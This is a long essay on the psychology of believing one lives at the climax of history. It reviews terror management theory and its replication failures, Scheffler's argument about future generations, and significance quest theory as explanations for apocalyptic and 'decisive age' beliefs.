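# Why People Want to Believe They Live at the Climax of History: Death, Significance, Stories and the Case of AI

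## What the belief claims and how a motive could produce it

The climax belief is that one's own time is the decisive or final stage of history. People have held it in many periods and expressed it in very different terms. Many early Christians expected Christ to return within a generation. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the same event in October 1844, and generations of Marxists looked forward to the end of capitalism. Atomic scientists have kept a "doomsday clock" since the mid-twentieth century to show how close they think the world is to destruction. Today some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some who warn against it, say the next few years will settle humanity's future.

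Psychologists and literary critics have suggested that the belief that one lives at the climax of history spreads partly because it is rewarding. It may ease the fear of death, make an ordinary life feel important, make events feel like a story, or give the believer a good role in that story. Testing these ideas requires being clear about what the believer believes and how wanting something to be true could lead someone to think it is.

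### Three claims in one belief

The climax belief combines three claims. The first is that what people do now will shape the future more than what people did in other periods. The second is that something is ending, whether the world, the species or a social order. The third is that the believer or their group has a role in the event, as witness, survivor or rescuer.

A person can believe one of these claims without believing the others. A historian can think that the statesmen of 1945 had unusual influence over what followed without thinking that history was about to stop, or that historians had any part in it. An astronomer who learned that an unstoppable comet would hit the Earth next year would believe in an ending, but would also conclude that nobody alive had any influence over the future. A devout person may feel sure of a place in God's plan and suppose that the plan has thousands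 of years still to run. A wish could therefore encourage belief in one claim without encouraging belief in the others. Believing in the comet, for example, would do little to satisfy a wish to be important.

"Ending" is the loosest of the three. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the social psychologist Matthew Billet explains that some people who talk about the end of the world mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, possibly into a utopia, and others the physical destruction of the planet. The idea can also be secular. *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse*, a paper on religious and secular readings of the pandemic, describes the religious and secular versions as mirror images that both grow out of disasters, social dislocation and dashed expectations. Its secular examples include Marx's end of capitalism and Francis Fukuyama's "end of history", neither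 of which requires anyone to die.

The influence claim is closely related to chronocentrism, the assumption that one's own period matters more than others. Jib Fowles introduced the term in the journal *Futures* in 1974, for the conviction that one's own times are supreme and that other periods pale in comparison. *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion* (Bellemare, 2013) quotes a later, sharper definition by the journalist Tom Standage: "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". Calling the belief egotism presupposes that it is wrong, but a person who really did live on a cusp would be right to say so. Fowles's wording leaves open whether the belief is true. Chronocentrism is also an assumption, whereas the climax belief can be a conclusion reached after looking at evidence.

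In a study by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, participants of every age reported that they had changed a lot in the past decade and expected to change relatively little in the next. The researchers named this pattern the "end of history illusion", and the economist Bellemare sees it as support for chronocentrism. The name is misleading here because the study measured people's own personalities, values and preferences. Someone who thinks their taste in music has settled for good may have no view about how their century ranks among others.

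### From a wish to a belief

People rarely just decide to believe what would please them. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Most researchers use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning in which the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal. People still look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find one, but they don't notice that their wish has influenced the search. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) describes the result as biased beliefs that feel objective.

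If someone would like to be living at the climax of history, that wish can influence their reasoning before they see any evidence, by affecting which question they ask. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of voters who compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Someone who wants to believe their own time is special has a similar choice. They can ask whether anything about the present has never happened before, though the answer is yes in every century. It is much less comfortable to ask whether people in earlier periods had equally good reasons to think their own time was special.

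People next search for evidence, in memory and in the world. Meta-analyses find that people prefer information that agrees with them and remember it somewhat better, but the memory effect is small and the results vary considerably between studies. People also seek out material that contradicts their views, sometimes to refute it. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore find the clearest case of motivated reasoning at a later stage, when people judge information already in front of them. People accept welcome claims quickly but examine unwelcome ones thoroughly, and usually find some fault. Someone who wants to believe they live at the climax of history would accept a forecast of upheaval by 2030 because it seems generally plausible, but would respond to a list of failed forecasts by looking for reasons why each of those cases was different.

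The people around a believer can also sustain the belief. Conversable Economist's *What Are Motivated Beliefs* (2016) summarises work by Russell Golman and colleagues on the "preference for belief consonance", the desire to agree with the people around one. This preference affects whom people mix with, what media they follow, and where they choose to live and work. People who disagree with their group often try to convert the others, and when that fails they sometimes change their own minds. So a newcomer may pick a group for its views and then hold those views because of the group, in which case the motive might be a wish for friends rather than any wish about history.

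The same article describes a classic experiment that bears on the role claim. Researchers cast some participants as prosecutors and others as defence attorneys, then had them read an account of a trial and judge whether the accused was guilty. The prosecutors leaned towards guilt and the defence attorneys towards innocence, so the role people were given beforehand changed how they read the account.

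Motivated reasoning has limits. In Kunda's account, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Hutmacher and colleagues report that the bias seems strongest where information is ambiguous, that rewards for accuracy reduce it, and that everyday experience limits it, since nobody stays convinced of a great athletic talent that every race disproves. Bénabou and Tirole, two economists who treat motivated beliefs as a trade-off between accuracy and desirability, add that such beliefs depend on what a person stands to lose by being wrong. Most of these limits look fairly weak for the climax belief, because evidence about the coming decades is ambiguous almost by definition and the decisive test may arrive late or never. But a believer who gives up a career or a pension for the belief has a lot to lose if it is wrong, and on Bénabou and Tirole's view that ought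 to encourage some care.

Intelligence does not clearly protect people from bias. In *Cure or curse*, Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025) propose that harder thinking reduces bias when a person mainly wants the truth and increases it when a person mainly wants a particular answer, because a clever reasoner can find better ways to justify that answer. They propose this to reconcile conflicting findings, and they know of no earlier study that meets all the conditions for testing it.

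A more serious difficulty is telling motivated reasoning apart from ordinary reasoning. People tend to want their existing beliefs to be true, so a policy's supporter who rejects a critical study may be protecting a wish or applying prior knowledge. *Known Unknowns* describes an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they favoured it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study. Some gave their ratings without knowing the study's results. Belief and desire each contributed to bias in the ratings. The problem takes an odd form with the climax belief, because many believers say, credibly, that they dread what they predict. Anyone who accuses them of wishful thinking has to identify a reward other than the event itself.

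### A reason to believe, or a comfort afterwards

Such a reward might also come only after the belief has formed. Someone persuaded by evidence that civilisation is in danger may then find that the belief brings purpose or good company. That could explain why the person keeps the belief, or holds it so calmly, but not how they came to believe it.

Much of the available evidence concerns comfort of this later kind. In *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, Levesque (2016) reports on five studies that found what the title describes. The comfort there comes from believing in the soul, and the result doesn't imply that people who believe in souls want the world to end. Billet also made a claim about coping, telling DW that people who expect a personal role in the apocalypse and a utopia after it can tolerate threats that distress others.

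To show that a need motivates people to adopt the belief, a researcher has to heighten the need and see whether belief rises. *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, a conference poster by Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), reports two studies of undergraduates that did this. In the first, with 141 students, some did an exercise that threatened their sense of meaning in life and others did one that strengthened it. Students who had said their lives had little meaning believed more in an impending apocalypse after the threat than after the boost; the other students did not. Because the study compared a threat with a boost, it is hard to know whether the threat raised belief or the boost lowered it. The second study, with 206 students, measured support for preparing for doomsday, for instance by stockpiling guns. The researchers expected a threat to meaning to increase support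 among cynical students. They found no significant effect in that group, but support fell among the least cynical. The belief questionnaires in both studies were short and not very reliable, and the researchers suggest a larger, preregistered follow-up.

In a more recent master's thesis, *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, Good (2026) tried to change the belief by varying whether participants thought abstractly or concretely and whether they focused on gains or on avoiding harm. Neither significantly affected belief in an imminent end. These are styles of thinking more than needs that an apocalypse could satisfy, so the result is only weak evidence against the motives discussed here. Still, there is little direct evidence that a need can produce the belief.

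### Who expects the end, and how they feel about it

The best recent evidence on the belief itself comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed and tested a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The sample included Catholics, Mainline Protestants, Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

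Earlier research had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. The new scale has five dimensions, which UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* sets out:

- perceived closeness: how soon the person expects the end
- anthropogenic causality: how far human action will bring it about
- theogenic causality: how far God or some other supernatural power will do so
- personal control: how much say the person feels they have in what happens
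- emotional valence: whether the person thinks the end will turn out well or badly

Nearly one in three of the American respondents expected the world to end within their lifetime. The researchers sought out religious variety, so the sample probably does not mirror the country exactly, but StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that in national polls, between 29% and 39% of Americans say they think they are living in the end times. Belief generally declined with age, except among Evangelicals and Muslims. Some decline is to be expected because older people have fewer years left in which the world could end.

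The figure is weaker evidence about belief in extinction than it seems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two small American samples for the chance that humans would die out this century, and the median answer was 5%. About two-thirds said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, and fewer than 7% said it would be good. Some people who expect "the end of the world" evidently have something other than extinction in mind, including people who expect a better world afterwards. The figure also covers only the ending claim. The scale's personal control dimension touches on role, but no dimension measures whether respondents think their own period has more influence than others.

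Each participant also read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). People who thought the end was close rated the risk as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a tenth of national income. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw more danger, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to back extreme action. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that these patterns held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The team was puzzled that people who saw the end as a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action to prevent it. Because this was a survey, it cannot show that the beliefs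 cause these attitudes. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the team tested the links with risk attitudes only in the United States.

The results for nonreligious people are awkward for the idea that the belief is attractive. They saw the end as less near than the religious groups did, and they did not see it as good. Evangelicals and Muslims took a more positive view of the end, and Evangelicals also scored highest among the Christian groups on closeness. This pattern fits the idea that people place the end nearer when they have something to look forward to, but a church that teaches that the end is both near and glorious would produce the same pattern without anyone wishing for anything. The secular version of the belief also mostly lacks a welcome ending, which is the most obvious attraction. Some nonreligious people do expect catastrophe soon, though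 they don't show up in the group average. They would need some other reward, most likely from the influence claim or the role claim.

That lets us make a specific prediction from each of the four proposed motives. Terror management theory holds that people cling to worldviews and self-esteem partly to contain their fear of death. Significance quest theory links devotion to a cause with the desire to matter. The critic Frank Kermode argued that people need endings to make sense of the time they live in, and research on narrative identity studies the stories people tell about their own lives. The table shows which part of the climax belief each motive should contribute to, and a result that would be evidence for that motive.

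| Proposed motive | Part of the belief it should feed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Something is ending, in versions where a people, a cause or the self survives | Reminders of death raise belief in hopeful endings more than in bleak ones |
| Need to matter | This time has unusual influence, and one's group has a role in it | People who feel insignificant take up the belief more readily |
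| Need for endings | Something is ending, with or without a role for the believer | People prefer a definite end to an open future, even when the end is bad |
| Heroic self-story | Oneself or one's group has a role | Belief is stronger where it gives the believer something difficult to do |

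## Fear of death and the wish to outlast it

The best-known account of how fear of death shapes belief is *The Denial of Death* (1973), by the American anthropologist Ernest Becker. Becker argued that humans die and rot like any other animal, but they can also reflect on themselves and imagine eternity, so they know they will die. He thought nobody could live with this knowledge constantly in view, so people push it out of mind, mainly by trying to become part of something that death can't destroy.

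Societies make this possible through what Becker called hero systems, which are sets of roles and standards for judging what a worthwhile life is, together with a promise that such a life has lasting value. A soldier dies for a country that will outlive him, a scientist adds to a body of knowledge, and a devout person earns a place in heaven. Becker counted modest lives as heroic too, because someone who does a respectable job and raises a family also earns a sense of permanence. He thought secular societies had hero systems as well, in which money, progress or revolution could take the place of gods.

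Becker also thought hero systems explained a good deal of human cruelty. If my permanence depends on my way of life being the right one, people who live differently threaten me. *Escape from Evil*, published in 1975 after his death, argues that people do some of their worst harm while trying to rid the world of evil, because nothing is more heroic than defeating it. A final struggle that decides everything would naturally appeal to people with this motive.

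Becker's evidence came from psychoanalysis, philosophy and anthropology. He ran no experiments, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against his argument. If a person says they fear death, that supports it, and if they say they don't, Becker can reply that their hero system is working.

### From fear of death to defence of a worldview

In the 1980s three psychologists, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, tried to make Becker's argument testable. Their terror management theory holds that awareness of death would cause overwhelming anxiety if people had no protection from it. The protection comes from a cultural worldview, meaning a shared picture of what the world is like and how people should live. People who live up to its standards gain self-esteem and a sense of belonging, and with them the feeling that they will in some way outlast their bodies.

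*Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* describes two forms the wish to outlast death can take. Literal immortality is the survival of the person, for instance as a soul or through reincarnation. Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through children, works, a nation or a cause. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of symbolic immortality while studying survivors of Hiroshima.

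The theory's main prediction is that if people rely on a worldview to keep the fear of death away, reminding them of death should make them need it more and defend it more strongly. Psychologists call the reminder mortality salience. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard way of testing the prediction.

The experiment begins with a prime, in which some participants, chosen at random, write about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses in them and about what they think will happen to them as they physically die. The others answer the same two questions about something else, often dental pain. Dental pain is unpleasant but not fatal, so a difference between the groups should reflect something about death in particular.

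Everyone then spends a few minutes filling in a mood questionnaire or reading a dull story. This delay matters because the theory includes two kinds of defence. People first push thoughts of death away deliberately, by distracting themselves or telling themselves they are healthy. They are supposed to turn to their worldview for protection only later, when they have stopped making this effort and the thoughts have returned at the edge of awareness.

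Finally, participants read an essay about their country. In the American version, the supposed author is an immigrant who criticises the United States, and some participants also read an essay that praises it. They then answer questions about each author, such as how much they like the person. If the theory is right, people who wrote about death should be harder on the critic and warmer towards the admirer.

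For a long time the results looked strong. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and defensive responses, which is large for social psychology. Taken at face value, this means the average person who had written about death was more defensive than roughly three-quarters of those who hadn't.

### What the theory predicts about a decisive age

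Terror management theory makes different predictions about the climax belief depending on what people expect to happen. The belief should be attractive if they expect humanity to survive the decisive age, because taking part in it would offer a great deal of symbolic immortality. Participants could expect their actions to have effects for as long as there are human beings, and perhaps expect later generations to remember them as founders.

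Extinction would destroy symbolic immortality because it would leave no descendants, readers or fellow citizens. Lifton made this point about nuclear weapons, which he thought had damaged people's ability to imagine living on through their families and works. We would therefore expect someone who doesn't believe in a soul to resist evidence that humanity is about to die out. Religious believers have less reason to resist it, since they expect their souls to survive, and in some Christian prophecies the last generation of believers never dies.

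Anyone who prevented extinction would preserve everything that symbolic immortality depends on, for themselves and everyone else. The theory therefore suggests that secular believers should prefer warnings of a danger people can still avert to predictions of certain doom, even apart from the appeal of a heroic life story. Some people also expect the decisive age to end ageing in time for them. This is a wish for literal immortality, and it would lead them to forecast that the age will arrive within their own lifetimes.

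The first of two problems with using the theory this way is that symbolic immortality doesn't require a decisive age. A medieval mason who worked on a cathedral could expect to outlast his death because he belonged to something that would carry on much as before. A great transformation might threaten that hope, because his grandchildren might abandon his craft and his faith. So someone afraid of dying could reasonably want to live in an uneventful century.

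The second problem is that a death reminder should strengthen whatever worldview a person already has. Belief in a coming climax should therefore rise among people who already expect one, and stay the same or fall among people who believe in steady progress or think prophets of doom are cranks. So terror management theory might explain why people keep believing in a climax, but it is much less clear how it would explain why anyone starts to.

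### Soul believers and the end of humanity

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim about extinction fairly directly. In its five studies, people read an article predicting the end of humanity and said how far they accepted it. These studies were mentioned earlier as evidence that belief in a soul can make the end easier to accept, but the later ones also tested what happens when believers think about their legacy.

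In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. Soul believers might just have been less critical readers of science, so the second study, with 81 participants, added an unrelated scientific article. The two groups accepted it about equally.

The third study, with 80 participants, is more informative because it was an experiment. Soul believers usually care about their legacy on Earth as well as their souls, so some participants first answered a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality. Soul believers who had done this agreed less with the article than those who hadn't. In the fourth study, with 144 participants, one comparison group wrote about their own death and the other about dental pain. Levesque reports that soul believers who had thought about symbolic immortality again agreed less with the article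 than those in either comparison group.

Worry about their families could still have explained people's responses. In the fifth study, with 74 participants, the researchers moved the predicted catastrophe to between 50 and 200 years away, which they thought was late enough to spare the participants' friends, children and even grandchildren. Both effects still appeared with the later date.

The comparison between believers and nonbelievers is weak evidence on its own. Many people who believe in souls also belong to churches that teach that the world will end, so an article predicting its end may have matched what they already thought. Random assignment rules out this explanation for the effect of thinking about symbolic immortality, so the last three studies are better evidence. But they are small, especially when participants are split by both belief and experimental group, and I would want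 another laboratory to repeat them before relying on them.

If the results hold up, they count against a simple version of the idea that people believe in the end of the world because they fear death. Thinking about how they might live on made people less willing to accept that humanity would die out. Secular people can hope only for symbolic immortality, so their wish to outlast death should give them a reason to dismiss warnings of extinction. That fits Billet and colleagues' survey result for nonreligious Americans, although differences in religious teaching could also explain it.

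### Needing people who live after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a different explanation of why extinction would be so hard to accept. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that most people would be horrified even though the disaster would not shorten their own lives, and that many would lose interest in what they had been doing.

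People might be upset only because their children and friends would die in the collision. To rule out that explanation, Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, and the species ends when the last people have lived out their natural lives. Scheffler still expects widespread despair. Starting a long programme of cancer research would make little sense, but he suspects that people would also lose some of their enthusiasm for art and scholarship, and perhaps for more ordinary pleasures.

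Everyone knows that they and all the people they love will die, yet most people are still confident that what they do is worth doing. Scheffler argues that if the prospect of no one living after them would destroy that confidence, then in this respect the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He takes this to show that people are less selfish than they tend to suppose.

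A terror management theorist could accept the thought experiment but argue that the cancer researcher despairs because she has lost the cause that was going to carry part of her beyond death. Scheffler can reply that she needn't expect anyone to remember her, or care whether they do. Her work was worth doing because it would help patients, and now there will be none. An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. If the need for future people is a defence against death, it should be stronger in people who fear death more and should grow after a reminder of death, neither of which Scheffler's explanation requires.

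Scheffler's argument depends on a guess about how people would react, and some of the philosophers who comment on it in the same book are doubtful. Harry Frankfurt thinks friendship, music and difficult intellectual problems would still be worth caring about for their own sake. Susan Wolf questions whether the despair would be reasonable. Part of the discussion concerns a scene in *Annie Hall* where a boy stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Most viewers find this funny. But if extinction in billions of years is no reason to stop working, it isn't obvious why extinction in a hundred years would be.

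I think Scheffler is right about many long-term projects and less clearly right about music or friendship. Even this limited version of his claim gives people a reason to fear extinction that has nothing to do with their own deaths. So we can't infer that someone devoted to preventing human extinction is secretly trying to live for ever.

### Do death reminders really have this effect?

All these predictions assume that thinking about death changes how strongly people defend their worldviews. In the past decade, researchers who repeated the experiments with larger samples and chose their methods in advance have mostly failed to find this effect.

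In the largest attempt, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019), 21 laboratories in the United States used 2,220 participants to repeat a well-known 1994 study by Greenberg and others. The project's main purpose was to find out whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help, so about half the laboratories followed a procedure drawn up with advice from experts in terror management, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group found that writing about death made Americans favour the pro-American author. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) quotes the final estimate from the 2022 version as an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. An effect of that size would put the average person in the death group ahead of about 53% of the comparison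 group, where 50% would mean no difference.

Treger and colleagues planned their five studies to extend the theory rather than check it, for example by asking whether a romantic break-up has effects like those of a death reminder, but they couldn't reproduce the basic result. The studies had 203, 103, 230, 178 and 183 participants. In the third, people who had written about death rated the anti-American author more favourably than the comparison group did, 4.14 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale, the reverse of the prediction. The first two studies also asked participants to set bail for a woman arrested for prostitution, another traditional measure of whether people are defending their culture's values. The death group set slightly higher bail in one study and lower bail in the other, and neither difference was significant. When the researchers combined all five studies, the effect was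 close to zero.

Two other teams used measures closer to Becker's argument. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, ran preregistered experiments with 101 students in Norway and 784 Americans online. They measured patriotism and how people would divide an imaginary lottery prize, reasoning that someone who wanted to live on in other people's memories would give more to those outside the family. Death reminders did not increase giving outside the family and had no effect on patriotism. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated a study in which death reminders had made people prefer an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. With 128 volunteers, they found no evidence of the effect.

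The published record contains hundreds of successful earlier experiments, probably in part because researchers and journals tended to publish the successes. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, using several statistical methods that try to correct for this. With some methods they found a real average effect, and with others they found none. They concluded that some of the studies probably detected a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning replications to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier average.

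The typical study had about 28 people in each group. If the true correlation is 0.18, a study of that size would get a significant result only a little more than a quarter of the time. A literature made up almost entirely of successes must then be missing many failures, or contain many results that researchers reached by trying different analyses until one worked.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, a critical blog post about the same data, goes further. It estimates that only about 11% of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished failures, produced significant results (with an uncertainty range of 5% to 21%). Because chance alone would produce 5%, the low end of that range, the estimate can't rule out that every positive finding is false. The post does identify 15 results that are too strong to be explained by luck or selective reporting, but adds that errors or fraud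 could also produce such results.

In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a narrower set of studies, which tested whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations before correction for bias, and estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15 after it. Brian Burke, who led the favourable 2010 meta-analysis, co-wrote the paper.

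### What defenders of the theory say

Defenders have argued that the failed replications were not fair tests. Their most specific complaint is about Many Labs 4. In a 2020 reply, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out that the project's plan called for at least 40 participants in each experimental group, but that the team had included laboratories with fewer. When the three critics excluded those laboratories, they found a significant effect in the expected direction.

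Hoogeveen and colleagues then checked how much the answer depended on such decisions. For example, they could include every laboratory or only the large ones, and every participant or only white participants born in the United States, for whom some of the original researchers thought the essays would matter most. Combining these options gave 45 sets of data. The team used Bayesian methods, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas a conventional test can only fail to find one. Most of the analyses favoured no effect. An earlier version of the work, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), put the overall effect between 0.03 and 0.18 standard deviations, which would be too small for the typical study to detect. Chatard and colleagues are right about the plan, but their result depends on one of many defensible choices. The strictest selections also leave only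 a couple of hundred people, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Timing is another possible explanation. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after Donald Trump's election as president. In their blog post about the project, *Many Labs 4* (2019), Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff acknowledge that at least one of the original researchers said they wouldn't have run the study then. Students may well have read an essay criticising America differently that winter. But this can't explain the Norwegian result, from 2015, and a theory about a universal human fear ought to hold during a contentious election too.

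Online testing might also weaken the effect. People who answer surveys for money may rush through the questions about death or approach them rationally, and earlier work suggested that a rational frame of mind interferes with the response. Treger and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since they recruited most of their participants online and paid some of them 35 cents. But their fifth study tested most participants in person and still did not find the effect. *Defending one’s worldviews under mortality salience* is a registered report, meaning that a journal approved the study's plan before the results were in. It was designed to correct the faults of earlier replications and began with two laboratory experiments, but it also failed to find the effect.

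The theory has had one clear success in a large replication, though it came with a difficulty. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the step before worldview defence, in which writing about death is supposed to make death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 students. After writing about death or dental pain, some students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which had a possible death-related answer. COFF_ _, for example, could become "coffee" or "coffin". Students who had written about death gave an average of 0.17 more death-related answers than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra answer for every six students.

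Half the students read an article about a renovated hotel before doing the word task. According to the theory, people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later, so this delay should have produced more death words. It produced 0.2 fewer on average. One published comment, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, treats this as a serious contradiction that researchers in the field can't keep ignoring. Another, *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, argues that projects of this kind reveal little about whether an original study was sound, whatever their results.

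Rife and colleagues suggest that the writing task, which is two questions on a form, may bring death to mind too weakly to make people defend anything. That would reconcile their result with the failures elsewhere, and a bereavement or a cancer diagnosis might still have the effect. I find this plausible. But it means that the experiments, which were supposed to supply the evidence Becker's argument lacked, don't supply much. It is not very surprising that people think of the word "coffin" after spending several minutes writing about their death, and writing about most other topics would probably bring related words to mind in the same way.

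### Death reminders and belief in the end times

At least one experiment has measured belief in an approaching end after reminding people of death. In *Death and end times* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2018), the reminder increased apocalyptic beliefs based on religious prophecy among people high in religious fundamentalism and decreased them among people low in it.

This result is what we would expect if reminders of death strengthen the worldview people already have. Fundamentalists became more convinced of a prophecy from their own religion, while others became less convinced of it. This is evidence against the idea that fear of death draws people in general towards belief in the end of the world. It also doesn't show that fear made anyone adopt the belief, since the people who became more convinced were the most likely to have held it already. Similar findings have replicated poorly,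 so a single experiment that found opposite effects in different people needs repeating.

Treger and colleagues tested whether thinking about human extinction works like a reminder of one's own death. In their first study, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Their ratings of the anti-American essay didn't differ significantly from those of people who had written about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. The usual death reminder had no effect in that study either, so the result provides little evidence on whether extinction frightens people in the same way as their own deaths.

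No one appears to have tested whether a reminder of death makes people more likely to think that their own time has unusual influence over the future, the part of the climax belief that should offer secular people the most symbolic immortality. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by reminding half the participants of death and then asking all of them separate questions about how much influence the present has, whether humanity will survive it, and whether they have any part to play. They would need about 200 people in each group, following the advice of Chen and colleagues. If the theory is right, the reminder should make people whose worldview already allows for a decisive age that humanity survives more likely to believe in one, and make people who don't expect their souls to survive less likely to believe in human extinction.

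## The need to matter

People can want their lives to count for something without being afraid to die. A man who has just lost his job may long for his neighbours' respect and hardly think about death. Significance quest theory starts from the wish to matter. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues first used the theory to explain terrorism. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a general account of human motivation.

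Kruglanski and colleagues use "significance" to mean social worth, or having the respect of people whose good opinion one wants. People earn it by living up to the values they share with those others. It usually goes together with self-esteem, but not always. A civil-rights leader in the 1960s could think well of himself and still know that much of the country looked down on him. Kruglanski and colleagues think this lack of social worth, more than any lack of self-esteem, drove movements like his.

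The need for significance, like hunger, affects what people do only when something arouses it. A loss of significance can arouse it, and may come from failure, rejection, humiliation or an insult to one's nation or religion. The threat of a loss can also arouse it, as when a soldier expects his comrades to despise him unless he volunteers for a dangerous mission. So can the chance to gain significance, even if nothing has gone wrong in a person's life.

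Unlike terror management theory, Kruglanski and colleagues' theory treats thinking about death as only one of many experiences that can make people feel insignificant. It also holds that some people seek significance out of ambition, with no threat to defend against. They suggest that this ambition may have no clear upper limit. Someone repairing a loss, by contrast, can stop once they are back where they were.

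In one experiment, American students who recalled feeling humiliated then endorsed more extreme versions of their own party's values, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. In another, which looked at a possible gain in significance, people who wrote about a personal hero then reported a stronger desire to matter than a comparison group did. But the humiliation study, like the experiments on death reminders, doesn't show that anyone adopted a new belief.

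### Need, narrative and network

People have to learn what will earn them respect, though they don't have to learn to eat when hungry. According to the theory, they learn it from a narrative, a story shared by a community about which actions and qualities serve something valuable. Depending on the story, a community may respect courage in battle, scholarship or wealth. Becker's idea of hero systems is much the same.

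The third element is the network, the people who share the narrative. They make it believable, since it is hard to keep believing a story that no one else accepts, and they respect members who live up to it. The need explains why a person makes an effort, and the narrative and network explain what the effort is for.

An experiment with Dutch adults illustrates how the elements combine. Participants first rated how much their family and friends valued volunteering. The researchers then frustrated some participants' pursuit of a goal, which should make people feel less significant. The frustrated participants whose family and friends valued volunteering were the most willing to help refugees. In a similar experiment, Americans read about the war in Syria and were told either that college-educated people like them supported military intervention or that they opposed it. Frustration moved participants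 towards the view they had read their peers held.

On this account, people who feel insignificant come to believe that they live at the climax of history only if they also meet people who believe it and who admire those who act on it. Otherwise, their need to matter might lead them to train for a marathon or stand for the town council.

The closest test is Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge's first study, on threats to students' sense of meaning. Its result loosely fits the theory, but meaning is broader than social worth, and the researchers measured belief in an ending, not belief that the present has unusual influence over the future. They also didn't report whether the students knew anyone who expected an apocalypse.

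### Why a decisive age suits the need

Kruglanski and colleagues suggest that the significance a person gains from an action depends on how well the action serves a value, how highly the group ranks that value, how far the group agrees about it, and how long the gain will last. In their example, someone who discovers a cure for a disease will probably earn more respect than someone who cares for stray animals. They present these as untested predictions.

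The climax belief does well on most of these criteria. If everything that comes later depends on the next few years, getting those years right matters more than any other cause, because the other causes depend on it too. The result also lasts, since by assumption no later generation will be able to reverse it. And because time is short, people have something to lose as well as something to gain, since anyone who stays out will have missed the one time when taking part mattered.

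The narrative of living in a decisive age is therefore a very efficient way to gain significance. Most other ways require a person to do something harder, or to do it better than other people, but this one makes whatever believers already do feel more important, including the dull parts. An accountant who moves from a furniture company to an organisation trying to save humanity does the same work, but she can now think of her spreadsheets as part of the most important project in history.

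It can have the opposite effect on people with no part to play. If a few presidents or engineers are about to settle the future, an ordinary person has less influence over it than in a quieter century, when millions of small decisions add up. So the need to matter should draw people to the influence claim only when it comes with the role claim, and to movements that have room for recruits.

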